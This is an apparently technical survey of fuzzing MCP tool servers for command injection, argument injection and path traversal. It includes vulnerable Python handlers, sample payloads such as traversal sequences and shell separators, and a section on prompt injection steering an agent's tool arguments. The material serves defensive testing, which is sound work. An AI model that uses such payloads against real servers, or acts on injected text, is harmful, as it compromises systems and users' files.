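# Protocol-aware fuzzing of LLM tool interfaces for command injection and path traversal

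## Tool servers, injection flaws and fuzzing

Protocol-aware fuzzing tests the programs that language-model agents use to act on files, databases and other software. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, which are functions it can call by writing their names and arguments. The tools usually sit in a separate program called the tool server, and the code that runs when a tool is called is its handler. If a handler passes an argument unchecked to a command shell or the file system, anyone who can influence that argument may be able to run commands or read files that the developer did not mean to expose. To find such handlers, a protocol-aware fuzzer connects to the server as an ordinary client would, requests the list of tools, and sends each tool many well-formed calls containing hostile values.

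Most agents now reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic published in November 2024. In its security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency says MCP has become the de facto standard for connecting AI services.

### One tool call, from the model to the handler

MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that the user runs; the Model Context Protocol documentation gives Claude Code as an example. It holds the conversation, passes text to and from the model, and enforces the user's permissions. For each server, the host creates a client that exchanges messages only with that server. The server may be a process on the user's own machine or a remote service. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the official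 specification, a server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that the call a handler receives does not show whether a file name came from the user's request or from a web page that the model had just read.

Two invented tools will serve as examples throughout. `read_note` returns the text of a note from a workspace folder, and `convert_file` turns a document in that folder into plain text. A server advertises each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. For `read_note` the entry might look like this:

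```json
{
  "name": "read_note",
  "description": "Read a note from the workspace folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "note": { "type": "string", "description": "File name of the note" }
    },
    "required": ["note"]
  }
}
```

Suppose the user wants to see a to-do list. The host gives the model the request together with the tool's entry. The model's output then contains a structured passage that names `read_note` and gives `todo.txt` as the value of `note`. So far this is only text. The host recognises the format, may show the call to the user for approval, and hands it to the client for the notes server. The client sends the following message (minus some metadata that the current version of the protocol requires in every request):

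```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_note",
    "arguments": { "note": "todo.txt" }
  }
}
```

The server matches the name to a handler and, if the developer has set this up, checks the arguments against the schema. The handler opens the file and returns its text. The client passes the result to the host, which adds it to the model's context, and the model produces its next output.

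User approval is a weaker safeguard than it may look. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and says a human "should" always be able to deny a call, but the protocol does not require this or prescribe a particular user interface.

### Path traversal and command injection

Here are careless handlers for the two tools, in Python. `convertdoc` is an imaginary command-line converter.

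```python
import os, subprocess

WORKSPACE = "/srv/notes"

def read_note(note):
    path = os.path.join(WORKSPACE, note)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()

def convert_file(source):
    command = "convertdoc " + source
    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True, cwd=WORKSPACE,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

`read_note` opens `/srv/notes/todo.txt` when given `todo.txt`. If it is given `../private.txt`, it builds the path `/srv/notes/../private.txt`. The operating system reads `..` as "the parent folder" and opens `/srv/private.txt`, and the handler returns the contents. This flaw is called path traversal, and it is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE-22* covers any product that builds a path from outside input,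 intends the path to stay beneath a restricted folder, and fails to neutralise the elements that lead out of it. The definition also covers absolute paths. Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder when the second part begins with a slash, so `read_note` will open another file if given its full path, even if that path contains no `..`.

`convert_file` is vulnerable because `shell=True` passes the whole string to a command shell. The input `report.odt` produces `convertdoc report.odt`, as intended. If the input is `report.odt; echo injected`, the shell runs the converter and then `echo`, because a semicolon separates commands in a Unix shell. Any other command in place of `echo` would also run, with the server's privileges. This is command injection, which MITRE lists as *CWE-78* (OS command injection). *Building Secure MCP Servers*, from the security company Snyk, shows the same mistake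 in a JavaScript tool that looks up a software package by pasting its name into a shell command.

In security testing, a sink is the operation where a malicious value causes harm, such as `open` in `read_note` or `subprocess.run` in `convert_file`. A payload is an argument value that a tester or attacker chooses to trigger a suspected flaw.

### The standard repairs, and a flaw that survives one of them

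To repair the command injection, the developer stops building a string and passes the program and its arguments as a list:

```python
subprocess.run(["convertdoc", source], cwd=WORKSPACE,
               capture_output=True, text=True)
```

The operating system now starts `convertdoc` without a shell and passes it `source` as one argument, semicolon included. The converter fails because no file has that name. JavaScript developers can get the same effect by replacing Node's `exec` with `execFile`, as Snyk recommends. Where a library can do the conversion inside the server's own process, MITRE prefers that to starting an external program. Filtering out dangerous characters is a worse fix because some fields need them. MITRE gives the example of an email subject line, which may legitimately contain a semicolon.

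For path traversal the standard repair is to resolve the path completely and only then check where it leads:

```python
def inside_workspace(name):
    base = os.path.realpath(WORKSPACE)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
        raise ValueError("path leaves the workspace")
    return path
```

`read_note` would then open `inside_workspace(note)`. The order of the steps matters. In one MITRE example, a program accepts any path beginning with `/safe_dir/`, including `/safe_dir/../important.dat`, which lies outside the folder. In another, the program deletes only the first `../` from the input, so a path that repeats the sequence can still get through.

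Even after resolution, a plain text comparison can wrongly place `/srv/notes-old` inside `/srv/notes`, because the first path begins with the second. Snyk's version of the check avoids this by adding a path separator to the end of the folder name before comparing. However, it relies on Node's `path.resolve`, which works on the text of a path and does not follow symbolic links (file-system entries that point to another location), so the check would accept a link inside the folder that points outside it. `realpath` follows such links, which is one reason to prefer it.

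Passing a list of arguments removes the shell from `convert_file` but still allows argument injection, number 88 in the catalogue. In this flaw, the hostile value adds options to a fixed command, whereas in command injection it changes which commands run. `convertdoc` still interprets the values it receives, and command-line programs commonly treat a value with a leading dash as an option. If `source` is `--help`, the converter harmlessly prints its manual, but an option that names an output file or a helper program to run would be harmful.

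MITRE's *CWE-88* illustrates the difference with a program that lists files and allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a file name. The rule blocks semicolons and slashes but allows `-aR`, which makes the program list the whole directory tree. MITRE suggests requiring the file name to start with a letter or digit, or placing `--` before it, which many programs conventionally treat as the end of the options.

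`convert_file` also still allows path traversal, since nothing prevents the converter from reading `../private.txt`. The helper function from `read_note` takes care of that, and it returns an absolute path, which begins with a slash and so cannot pass for a dash option:

```python
def convert_file(source):
    command = ["convertdoc", "--", inside_workspace(source)]
    result = subprocess.run(command, capture_output=True, text=True)
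    return result.stdout
```

### Why arguments from a model count as untrusted

A developer might object that nobody hostile calls these handlers, because the caller is a model acting for the user and has no evident reason to send `../private.txt`.

A model's output depends on everything in its context, and an agent's context fills with other people's text, such as web pages, e-mails, documents and the results of earlier tool calls. An attacker who can write some of that text may be able to steer the output, which is called prompt injection. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this problem differs in kind from older injection flaws. A database engine can keep instructions and data apart when a query passes the data as separate parameters. A language model only predicts the next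 token from all the text so far, so there may never be a complete fix. The post therefore advises assessing a system as though an attacker had direct access to its tools, and relying on safeguards that do not depend on a model. The check in `inside_workspace` is one such safeguard.

Host-side experiments support the same conclusion. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) examined six frameworks for building agents. In all six, text that a model repeated on request could come out in the format of a tool call, which the framework then executed. The frameworks recognised the format, but it doesn't record who chose the values. Ananto and colleagues conclude that a handler should treat every argument that satisfies the tool's schema as potentially hostile. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, similarly counts user prompts, retrieved text and third-party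 data as untrusted input in the command injection entry of its beta MCP Top 10.

An attacker may not need to go through the model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server exposed by a website is a web API and accepts requests from any client that can send them. A server that runs only as a local process behind one host is less exposed, and attacks through the model matter most there.

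Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *VIPER-MCP* that an agent may rewrite an overtly malicious value before sending the call, so they report a flaw only after a prompt has driven an agent all the way to the sink. Ananto and colleagues test the handler first and treat delivery through a model as a separate question. *VIPER-MCP*'s stricter standard gives better evidence that an attack works in practice. But a user can connect the same server to a less cautious model, so a refusal in one test is weak evidence that the handler is safe.

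The schema does not settle the matter either, because it only requires the argument to `read_note` to be a string, and `../private.txt` is one. A stricter schema could help somewhat. JSON Schema, which MCP tools use to define their arguments, allows a pattern that forbids slashes, but this would also rule out notes in subfolders, and no pattern can determine where a symbolic link leads. Many of the constraints on an argument are stated only in prose, if at all. As Ananto and colleagues observe, one string may hold a database query and another a web address, and a phrase such as "file within the workspace" implies a limit that the type does not express. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but each server's developer must implement that validation, and the NSA guide quotes the protocol's own documentation as saying that MCP cannot enforce its security principles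 at the protocol level.

Some tools are designed to run commands, such as a coding agent's terminal tool whose single argument is a shell command, so Sun and colleagues exclude them from their count of vulnerabilities. Attackers can still abuse these tools through prompt injection, but the remedies are sandboxes, narrow permissions and user approval, since escaping the argument would break the tool. This complicates fuzzing because a reply can't be interpreted without knowing the tool's purpose. The word `injected` is evidence of a flaw when `convert_file` returns it, but not when a terminal tool does. A build tool that accepts "extra compiler options" falls between these two cases.

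### Fuzzing and its vocabulary

Barton Miller and colleagues coined the word "fuzz" in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing more broadly, as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" beyond the inputs the program expects. These inputs need not be random or malformed. This matters for tools such as `read_note`, whose developer expects the names of notes but whose schema accepts any string. The payloads of interest are valid under the schema but outside what the developer had in mind.

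A fuzzer repeatedly picks a starting point, generates test inputs, runs the target on them, judges the outcome, and adjusts its plan for the next round. Many fuzzers start from seeds, which are initial inputs from which they make variants. For `read_note`, a natural seed is `todo.txt`, and a variant might put `../` in front of it. According to *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating the work around fuzzing, a diverse set of seeds lets a fuzzer explore the program's deeper behaviour instead of spending effort working out the input format. Random bytes are hardly ever a valid request, so a tool server rejects them while parsing and no handler runs, which is the practical reason for making a fuzzer protocol-aware.

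The harness is the code that starts the target, feeds it the test inputs and records what happens. In a conventional set-up, it receives raw bytes from the fuzzer, converts them into the form the target expects, and calls the target. For a tool server, it has to start the server, connect as a client and wrap each value in a tool call. *Orion* lists spurious crashes, misuse of the interface and exhausted resources among the effects of a bad harness, and all of these can hide genuine flaws.

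A fuzzer's oracle is the rule it uses to decide whether a run has exposed a flaw. Early fuzzers simply checked whether the program crashed. Manès and colleagues allow an oracle to check any security policy whose violation can be observed in an execution, and fuzzing tool servers requires this broader definition. When `read_note` returns the contents of `/srv/private.txt`, the server reports success without crashing, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes misses the flaw.

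Code coverage measures which parts of a program the test inputs have executed. Testers often count it in branches or in basic blocks, which the glossary in *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) defines as straight-line stretches of instructions with no branching inside them. The two kinds of fuzzer that matter for tool servers differ mainly in whether they use coverage information.

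A black-box fuzzer does not observe the target's internals. *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes* (2026) describes black-box fuzzers as working without any feedback from execution, whereas Manès and colleagues define them as able to observe inputs and outputs. The second definition fits tool servers better, because every call produces a reply that the fuzzer can read.

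A coverage-guided fuzzer also receives a record of the code that each input executed, usually because the tester has added measuring instructions to the program. Researchers often call this "grey-box" fuzzing to distinguish it from white-box methods, which analyse the program in depth. When an input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Suppose `convert_file` handled spreadsheets in a separate branch. A variant that happened to end in `.csv` would enter that branch, and the fuzzer would then make further variants of it. *SysFuSS* (2026), a paper on fuzzing firmware, describes this process as continuing until coverage stops growing.

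Coverage guidance needs access to the running code. A tester has that access for an open-source server on a local machine but rarely for a remote service, where black-box fuzzing may be the only choice. High coverage also doesn't mean that a fuzzer has tried the dangerous values. A single harmless call with `todo.txt` executes every line of the vulnerable `read_note`, and the call with `../private.txt` executes the same lines.

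## Opening a session and finding the tools

A call with `../private.txt` can expose the flaw in `read_note` only if it reaches the handler. The server must first decode the message, accept the client's protocol version, recognise the method and find the tool, and it may refuse the request at any of these steps. A protocol-aware fuzzer constructs requests that pass all of them, so the payload reaches the handler. It also requests the tool list from the server, so the tester doesn't have to describe each server by hand.

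The steps depend on the version of MCP, which is named by date. Through revision 2025-11-25, a client had to complete a handshake before doing anything else. The current revision, 2026-07-28, has no handshake and no sessions. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) calls the older versions "legacy", the new one "modern", and software that supports both "dual-era". The documentation of the two fuzzers described below predates the change, so this section describes the legacy handshake first.

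### The legacy handshake

The handshake in Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) has three messages. The client opens with `initialize`, which gives its name, the protocol version it wants and the optional features it supports:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "clientInfo": { "name": "notes-fuzzer", "version": "0.1" },
    "capabilities": {},
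    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"
  }
}
```

The server replies with the same kinds of information about itself. If it supports the requested version, it must return that version. Otherwise it offers another one, and a client that does not support the offer should disconnect. The client then sends the third message, a `notifications/initialized` notification that needs no reply, and normal operation begins.

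In MCP, the optional features are called capabilities. A fuzzer checks the server's reply for `tools`, because a server without this capability has no tools to call. The client declares capabilities too, and the empty list above means, among other things, that the server cannot request user input through this client. A tool that needs that input may stop early, so the capabilities a fuzzer declares can affect how much code it reaches.

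Servers react differently to a fuzzer that skips the handshake and starts with `tools/call`. Most servers leave the protocol to a software development kit (SDK), a library that decodes messages and passes valid calls to the handlers. In *MCPGuard*, a study of two official SDKs, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent a request before initialization and got an error from the session code. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a migration guide for the official TypeScript SDK, says that local servers built on the official Rust SDK exit on any request that comes before `initialize`, and that some other local servers never answer.

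No handler runs in any of these cases, so a fuzzer that counted every exit and timeout as a flaw would report findings that have nothing to do with the tools.

### Listing and calling the tools

After the handshake, the client sends `tools/list` and receives entries like the one for `read_note` in the previous section. Long lists come in pages. Every page except the last includes a `nextCursor` value, which the client sends back to get the next page. A fuzzer that ignores this value tests only the tools on the first page, and the tester gets no error about the missing ones.

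The client can now send `tools/call`. A successful reply holds the tool's output in a `content` field. If the call fails because of a problem such as an unknown tool name or a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error, which has an error object in place of the result. If the tool itself fails, the server returns a tool execution error, which is an ordinary result with `isError` set to true.

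A protocol error usually means that no handler ran. A tool execution error is harder to interpret because the Model Context Protocol specification uses it for both failed input validation and failures inside the tool. The reply may therefore come from a schema check or from a handler that has already tried to open a file. The wording of the message often helps distinguish the two. For example, "no such file" suggests that `read_note` called `open`.

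### Local and HTTP transports

Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) defines two standard ways to carry these messages. Local servers use stdio, short for standard input and output. The client starts the server as a child process, writes one JSON message per line to its input, and reads the replies from its output. A line break inside a payload must be escaped in the JSON, or the server will read the message as two broken ones. The server may also write logs to a separate error stream, which can help a tester locate a failure, but under the specification clients should not assume that output there indicates an error. The fuzzer controls the process and can restart it after a crash, but each restart of a legacy server requires a new handshake.

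Remote servers use Streamable HTTP. The client sends every message as a POST request to a single address and must accept the reply as either one JSON object or a stream of events. In the legacy versions, the server may include a session identifier in the `MCP-Session-Id` header of its handshake reply, and the client must then repeat it in each later request. The client must also send the agreed version in an `MCP-Protocol-Version` header.

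A server may end a session at any time. It then answers requests from that session with HTTP status 404 until the client performs a new handshake. If this happened a hundred calls into a run of ten thousand, the other 9,900 would test nothing unless the harness detected the 404s and reconnected.

### The July 2026 revision

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the new revision on 28 July. The main purpose was to make large remote services easier to run. A legacy session tied a client to one copy of the server, or forced all the copies to share session data, whereas any copy can answer a modern request. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a field called `_meta`, and HTTP requests repeat the method and the tool name in headers. A complete call to `read_note` looks like this:

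```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_note
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    },
    "name": "read_note",
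    "arguments": { "note": "todo.txt" }
  }
}
```

A client can send this as its first message. To learn the server's versions and capabilities beforehand, it can call `server/discover`, a new method that every modern server must implement.

A fuzzer no longer has to complete an opening sequence, but each request has more parts that must agree. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server to reject a request if its headers and body differ. A server may also mark a tool argument in its schema with `x-mcp-header`, and the client must then copy the argument's value into a header. If the notes server marked `note` this way, and a fuzzer put `../private.txt` in the body but left `todo.txt` in the header, the server would return HTTP status 400 without running `read_note`.

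Removing sessions also affects tools that need to keep state between calls. The specification suggests that one tool return an identifier, called a handle, which later calls pass back as an ordinary argument. In its shopping example, `create_basket` returns a `basket_id` and `add_item` requires one. If a fuzzer makes up `basket_id` values, the lookup will probably fail and the call will go no further.

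A client and server cannot communicate if one is legacy and the other supports only the modern version. The change will probably be gradual, because by default the TypeScript SDK's client still performs the 2025 handshake and the SDK's new entry point for HTTP servers accepts both legacy and modern clients.

A dual-era client can find out what a local server supports by sending `server/discover` and falling back to `initialize` if that fails. The TypeScript guide advises debugging tools not to do this by default, because a legacy server that doesn't respond delays the connection for the full timeout and because the extra message changes recorded logs. Both reasons also apply to fuzzers, which may restart a server many times and need to replay the exact messages that exposed a flaw.

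### Requests that never reach a handler

These are the main faults that stop a request early, with the response a tester can expect from a server that follows the specification:

| Fault | Where it applies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent before `initialize` | Legacy | An error, an exit or silence, depending on the software |
| Missing session identifier, if the server requires one | Legacy, HTTP | HTTP 400 |
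| Identifier of a session that has ended | Legacy, HTTP | HTTP 404 |
| `initialize` sent to a modern-only server | Modern | A rejection whose error code varies |
| Unsupported protocol version | Modern | Error −32022 with a list of supported versions |
| Headers and body disagree | Modern, HTTP | HTTP 400 with error −32020 |
| Unknown method | Modern, HTTP | HTTP 404 with error −32601 |
| Unknown tool | Both | A protocol error, such as −32602 |

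A fuzzer could receive only these responses and still report no vulnerabilities. Its results are therefore hard to interpret unless they separate the calls a handler answered from those the server refused.

### Protocol messages and tool arguments as separate targets

Some testers provoke protocol rejections on purpose, because the code that rejects messages can have flaws too. They send malformed messages, unknown methods or valid messages in the wrong order, and count a clean rejection as a pass. A fuzzer that targets a tool's arguments keeps the message valid and puts the hostile value inside it, because a call rejected by the protocol code never tests the tool.

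The two approaches also test code written by different people. The protocol code usually comes from an SDK. Sun and colleagues put downloads of the Python and TypeScript SDKs at over 97 million a month, so one flaw there can spread widely. The server developer writes the handler for `read_note`. Command injection and path traversal arise mainly in handlers, so argument fuzzing is the more direct way to look for them.

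MCP Server Fuzzer, an open-source command-line program, covers both targets. Its `tools` mode discovers the tools and tests each one ten times by default. Its `protocol` mode varies one type of protocol message that the tester selects. Before fuzzing protocol messages, the program runs a fixed set of checks against the specification. Other modes cover resources and prompts, the two other things an MCP server can offer. The program can send realistic values, aggressive values or both, and MCP Server Fuzzer's *Reference* lists aggressive as the default.

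As documented in June 2026, the program performs the `initialize` handshake automatically over Streamable HTTP, then repeats the session identifier and version header in later requests. This is how a legacy client behaves. The version header also shows that the client uses revision 2025-06-18 or later, because earlier revisions did not define it.

MCP Server Fuzzer also filters arguments for safety unless the tester turns the filter off. The filter protects the machine running the server, but it could block some values that would reveal an injection flaw, so testers need to read a clean result alongside the filter's record of what it blocked.

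mcpfuzz, a smaller open-source program, concentrates on tool arguments. It connects over stdio or HTTP, requests the tool list, and matches each tool to test patterns by the names and types of its parameters. It then sends the payloads and searches the replies for signs of a flaw. Of its seven patterns, path traversal applies to a parameter named `path` and command injection to one named `cmd`. The parameter of `read_note` is called `note`, so mcpfuzz would try a traversal there only if its pattern also covers that name. (The next section deals with the choice of argument values.)

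The mcpfuzz documentation doesn't specify a protocol version. It already had its present form in May 2026, when every final revision of MCP started sessions with a handshake, so mcpfuzz is presumably a legacy client too. The documentation recommends running every scan in an isolated container with no network access and a read-only file system, because a successful command injection runs a command on the server's machine.

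### Earlier fuzzers for network protocols and web services

Fuzzers followed protocol rules long before MCP existed. An FTP server, for example, refuses most file commands until the client has logged in, so a fuzzer that sends isolated messages tests little beyond the login code. AFLNet (Van-Thuan Pham, Marcel Böhme and Abhik Roychoudhury, 2020) starts from recorded client-server exchanges and varies their messages. It estimates the server's state from response codes and uses that estimate, along with code coverage, to choose which exchanges to vary next. In 2021 Roberto Natella and Pham released ProFuzzBench, a collection of network servers for comparing such fuzzers.

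RESTler, a 2019 fuzzer from Microsoft Research, applied a similar idea to web services. It reads a machine-readable description of a service and, as Sun and colleagues summarise it, infers which requests produce the values that other requests use. It can then, for example, create an account before trying to delete it.

An MCP server is in some respects easier to fuzz than the targets of AFLNet and RESTler. It supplies a list of its tools and their schemas on request while it is running, whereas AFLNet needs recorded traffic and RESTler needs an API description, which the tester has to obtain and which may be out of date. The order of calls also matters less, since the protocol lets a client call any listed tool at any time.

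Handles bring back part of the problem RESTler had to solve. The schema of `add_item` requires a `basket_id`, but nothing in the protocol links this argument to `create_basket`. A fuzzer has to infer the connection from names, descriptions or, if the developer has provided one, a tool's output schema.

### Conformance gaps in the official SDKs

*MCPGuard*, by Sun and colleagues, examines two official SDKs for conformance gaps, which are constraints that the specification declares but the SDK does not enforce. Because of these gaps, an SDK can accept invalid messages that a server developer might expect it to reject. The work is separate from *VIPER-MCP* and from an October 2025 system also called MCPGuard.

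The system first compares the protocol's machine-readable schema with the SDK's data models. One field in the schema, for instance, must hold a number between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK checked only that the value was a number, so it accepted 1001.

Other rules exist only in prose, and for these the system relies on a language model. It extracted 485 such rules, selected the SDK functions that shared terms with each rule, and asked GPT-5.5 three times whether the code lacked a required check. A rule became a candidate if GPT-5.5 reported a violation at least twice. A final stage tested the candidates from both comparisons by running the SDK's code or reviewing it in full context.

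This last stage rejected most of the candidates the language model had flagged. It confirmed 27 of 44 from the schema comparison but only 5 of 39 from the prose rules. The early request described above was among those rejected. The model had flagged a function for lacking an initialization check, but the check was elsewhere in the SDK.

The SDK developers reproduced and confirmed the 32 findings, 13 in Python SDK 1.26.0 and 19 in TypeScript SDK 1.29.0. Seven gaps occur in both, which leaves 25 distinct ones. In most, the SDK fails to check a format, particularly that of web addresses and other resource identifiers. The true number may well be higher, since the system found no code to examine for more than a quarter of the prose rules in each SDK.

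Two existing test suites found none of these gaps. Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance suite, and a suite from Yaw Labs reported no failures on required checks. Both suites mainly send valid messages to a running server, so they were unlikely to detect that the server would also accept invalid ones.

A test client built on the same SDK may also block malformed messages before sending them, because it runs its own validation. Sun and colleagues avoided this by writing raw HTTP requests. The same problem would limit a protocol fuzzer that uses an official client library.

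To see whether the gaps reach deployed software, the researchers sent three malformed values to 32 public TypeScript servers. All 32 accepted the first two, which were invalid web addresses in the client details sent during the handshake. The third was an invalid identifier in a request to read a resource, where the servers' own checks made a difference. Of the 21 servers that supported the request, 15 rejected the identifier, five searched for the resource and reported that it did not exist, and one accepted it.

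None of these results demonstrates command injection or path traversal. An invalid address in a client's details does harm only if later code displays or opens it. The experiments ended on 10 July 2026 and tested revision 2025-11-25, so they do not show how the SDK versions for the handshake-free protocol would perform.

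## Building test arguments from schemas and descriptions

Once a fuzzer can list a server's tools, it needs values for the `arguments` field that pass the server's validation but could still exploit a flaw in the handler. The schema helps with validation but gives little information about which values could exploit a flaw.

### Why random changes rarely reach the handler

Suppose a fuzzer takes the legacy call to `read_note` and changes one character at random. Without spaces, the message is 108 characters long, and only eight of those are the file name `todo.txt`. Changing a brace or quotation mark usually makes the JSON unreadable. Changing a letter in `tools/call` gives an unknown method, and changing one in the key `note` leaves a required argument missing. If the change lands in the file name, the handler runs but looks for something like `tado.txt`, which doesn't exist.

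The server rejects these messages at different stages. The SDK versions that Sun and colleagues studied decode the JSON, parse it into a typed message, apply session checks and then dispatch the call. The typed message for a tool call must contain a tool name, and `arguments`, if present, must be an object. These requirements don't cover the object's contents, which need a separate check against the tool's own schema.

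Whether a server makes that check depends on how its developer built it. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the official Python SDK, the `MCPServer` class generates a schema for each tool and rejects a bad argument before the developer's function runs. The lower-level `Server` class sends the schema to clients but never applies it to incoming calls. If a call to a `Server` tool omits a required argument, the handler starts and raises an exception, and the client receives error −32603 with a deliberately generic message. The rule of thumb that a protocol error means no handler ran is therefore wrong in this case.

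A call with a value of the wrong type is therefore wasted on a server built with `MCPServer`, but it may expose a fault in a handler that uses the lower-level class.

### Filling in a schema

A schema-driven fuzzer never edits the finished message. It generates the arguments from the schema and then wraps them in a correct tool call. To show the steps, suppose `read_note` gains three optional arguments:

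```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "note": { "type": "string", "description": "File name of the note" },
    "format": { "enum": ["plain", "html"] },
    "lines": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "first": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
        "last": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
      },
      "required": ["first", "last"]
    },
    "append": {
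      "type": "array",
      "items": { "type": "string", "description": "Another note to add" }
    }
  },
  "required": ["note"]
}
```

The fuzzer goes through the properties one at a time. For `format` it picks a value from the enum, the list of permitted values. `lines` is a nested object, so the fuzzer applies the same procedure to its two fields. For `append` it chooses a length and generates each element from the `items` entry. One possible result is:

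```json
{
  "note": "todo.txt",
  "format": "plain",
  "lines": { "first": 1, "last": 20 },
  "append": ["../private.txt"]
}
```

Only one value here is hostile, and it sits inside the array. A fuzzer that varied only top-level strings would never have tested it.

The other values need to work in the handler as well as satisfy the schema. If `note` were a random string, the handler would probably stop at "no such file" before it looked at `append`. No schema lists the notes that exist, so the tester may have to supply a real file name. If one call contains two hostile values, an error from the first may also hide the second.

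A server that validates its input will reject most payloads placed in an enum parameter. The permitted values still matter because each may lead to different code. If `read_note` used a shell command only to produce HTML, a shell separator in `note` would have no effect when `format` was `plain`. The fuzzer therefore has to combine the payload with each permitted format.

Schemas can also contain rules that span several arguments. Before the July 2026 revision, developers often left complex conditional rules to descriptions or application code, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A finalized MCP proposal now lets tool schemas use the full JSON Schema vocabulary, including `anyOf`, `oneOf` and `allOf`. For example, a tool might use `oneOf` to require either a note's name or its numeric identifier. A generator that filled in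 both would violate the schema on every call.

Some values a tool needs are missing from its schema. In the current protocol, a server can respond to a tool call by requesting more input, such as a user name, and the client then repeats the call with that input. The form-style request in the Model Context Protocol specification's example includes its own schema, so a fuzzer could fill in the form by the same method.

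Handles are harder to generate because, under the specification, servers without authentication should use long random identifiers. A call with an unknown handle should also, under the specification, return an error identifying the problem, so a tester can at least recognise it. Ananto and colleagues leave sequences of dependent calls to future work, so their fuzzer, ToFu, generates arguments for one tool at a time.

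Schema-driven generation was already common for web services. Sun and colleagues cite QuickREST and Schemathesis, which build test generators from machine-readable API descriptions. MCP Server Fuzzer's *Fuzzer Design* describes a similar approach for MCP, with two phases. In the realistic phase, every value satisfies the schema, and the fuzzer cycles through enum members and through the minimum, middle and maximum of numeric ranges. The aggressive phase inserts attack payloads, values just outside a range and values of the wrong type, but respects length and structure limits "when possible".

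### Three ways to match payloads to arguments

The simplest way to choose payloads is to send the same list to every string argument. This tests even arguments with unhelpful names or descriptions. The number of calls is often manageable. Ten payload classes with 20 values each, sent separately to four string arguments, make 800 calls. At ToFu's median speed of about 43 calls a second, they would take less than 20 seconds.

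The results are hard to interpret because the same value can be an attack in one argument and ordinary input in another. `read_note` should return an error for `../private.txt`, but a tool that searches the text of notes can accept it as a normal query. A fuzzer that treats every accepted traversal sequence as a flaw will wrongly report the search tool.

mcpfuzz uses the uniform approach only for general problems. It tests every tool for poor handling of empty or oversized input, for error messages that reveal internal details, and for missing resource limits. For the more specific flaws it matches on argument names. A parameter called `url`, for example, gets tests for server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an argument make the server contact an address its developer did not intend. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, presents a scanner called Corvus that draws on a curated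 payload collection for each exposed tool. It aims shell separators at "shell-adjacent" parameters and internal network addresses at parameters that take URLs.

Name matching is fast, and a tester can easily see why a test ran. But developers choose names freely, and `source` in `convert_file` is as uninformative as `note`. The original `convert_file` both passes `source` to a shell and reads it as a file name, so this one argument needs two classes of payload.

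A fuzzer can get more information from the natural-language descriptions that servers supply to the model. For example, the description "File name of the note" is enough to suggest testing for path traversal, whatever the argument is called. Interpreting these descriptions reliably usually takes a language model, and the result depends on how good the descriptions are.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu et al., 2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 open-source servers. For 77% of the tools, the parameter descriptions included operational constraints, such as input requirements or the scope of use. About 10% had empty parameter descriptions, and fewer than 2% stated security restrictions. A fuzzer can therefore often get the kind of value an argument expects from its description, but it usually has to infer the security rule.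 The researchers ranked repositories by GitHub stars, which favoured popular projects, so typical descriptions may be worse.

Descriptions can also be wrong. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 of 10,831 MCP servers, almost a third. If a description presents a file path as a title, a fuzzer that relies on it may skip the path traversal tests.

Tool descriptions explain what an argument means to the caller, so even an accurate one may omit how the handler uses it. The description of `convert_file` would naturally identify `source` as a document to convert. That suggests path traversal but not command injection, because it gives no hint that the first version of the handler builds a shell command.

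### How ToFu chooses checks and writes seeds

ToFu, published in October 2026, relies mainly on descriptions but combines them with the other two methods. Because servers declare their tools in different ways, its metadata parser first puts each tool's description, argument names and types into a common format. ToFu then matches the tool to 74 reusable checks, which Ananto and colleagues call "semantics-aware sanitizers".

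The paper defines a check by four parts. For path traversal they are:

| Part | What it specifies | Path traversal example |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which arguments the check suits | A short description for the model, and argument names such as `path`, `file` or `dir` |
| Input classes | Which hostile values to try | Traversal sequences, encoded variants and absolute paths |
| Expected property | What a safe tool should do | Reject traversal attempts and open only files inside the allowed folder |
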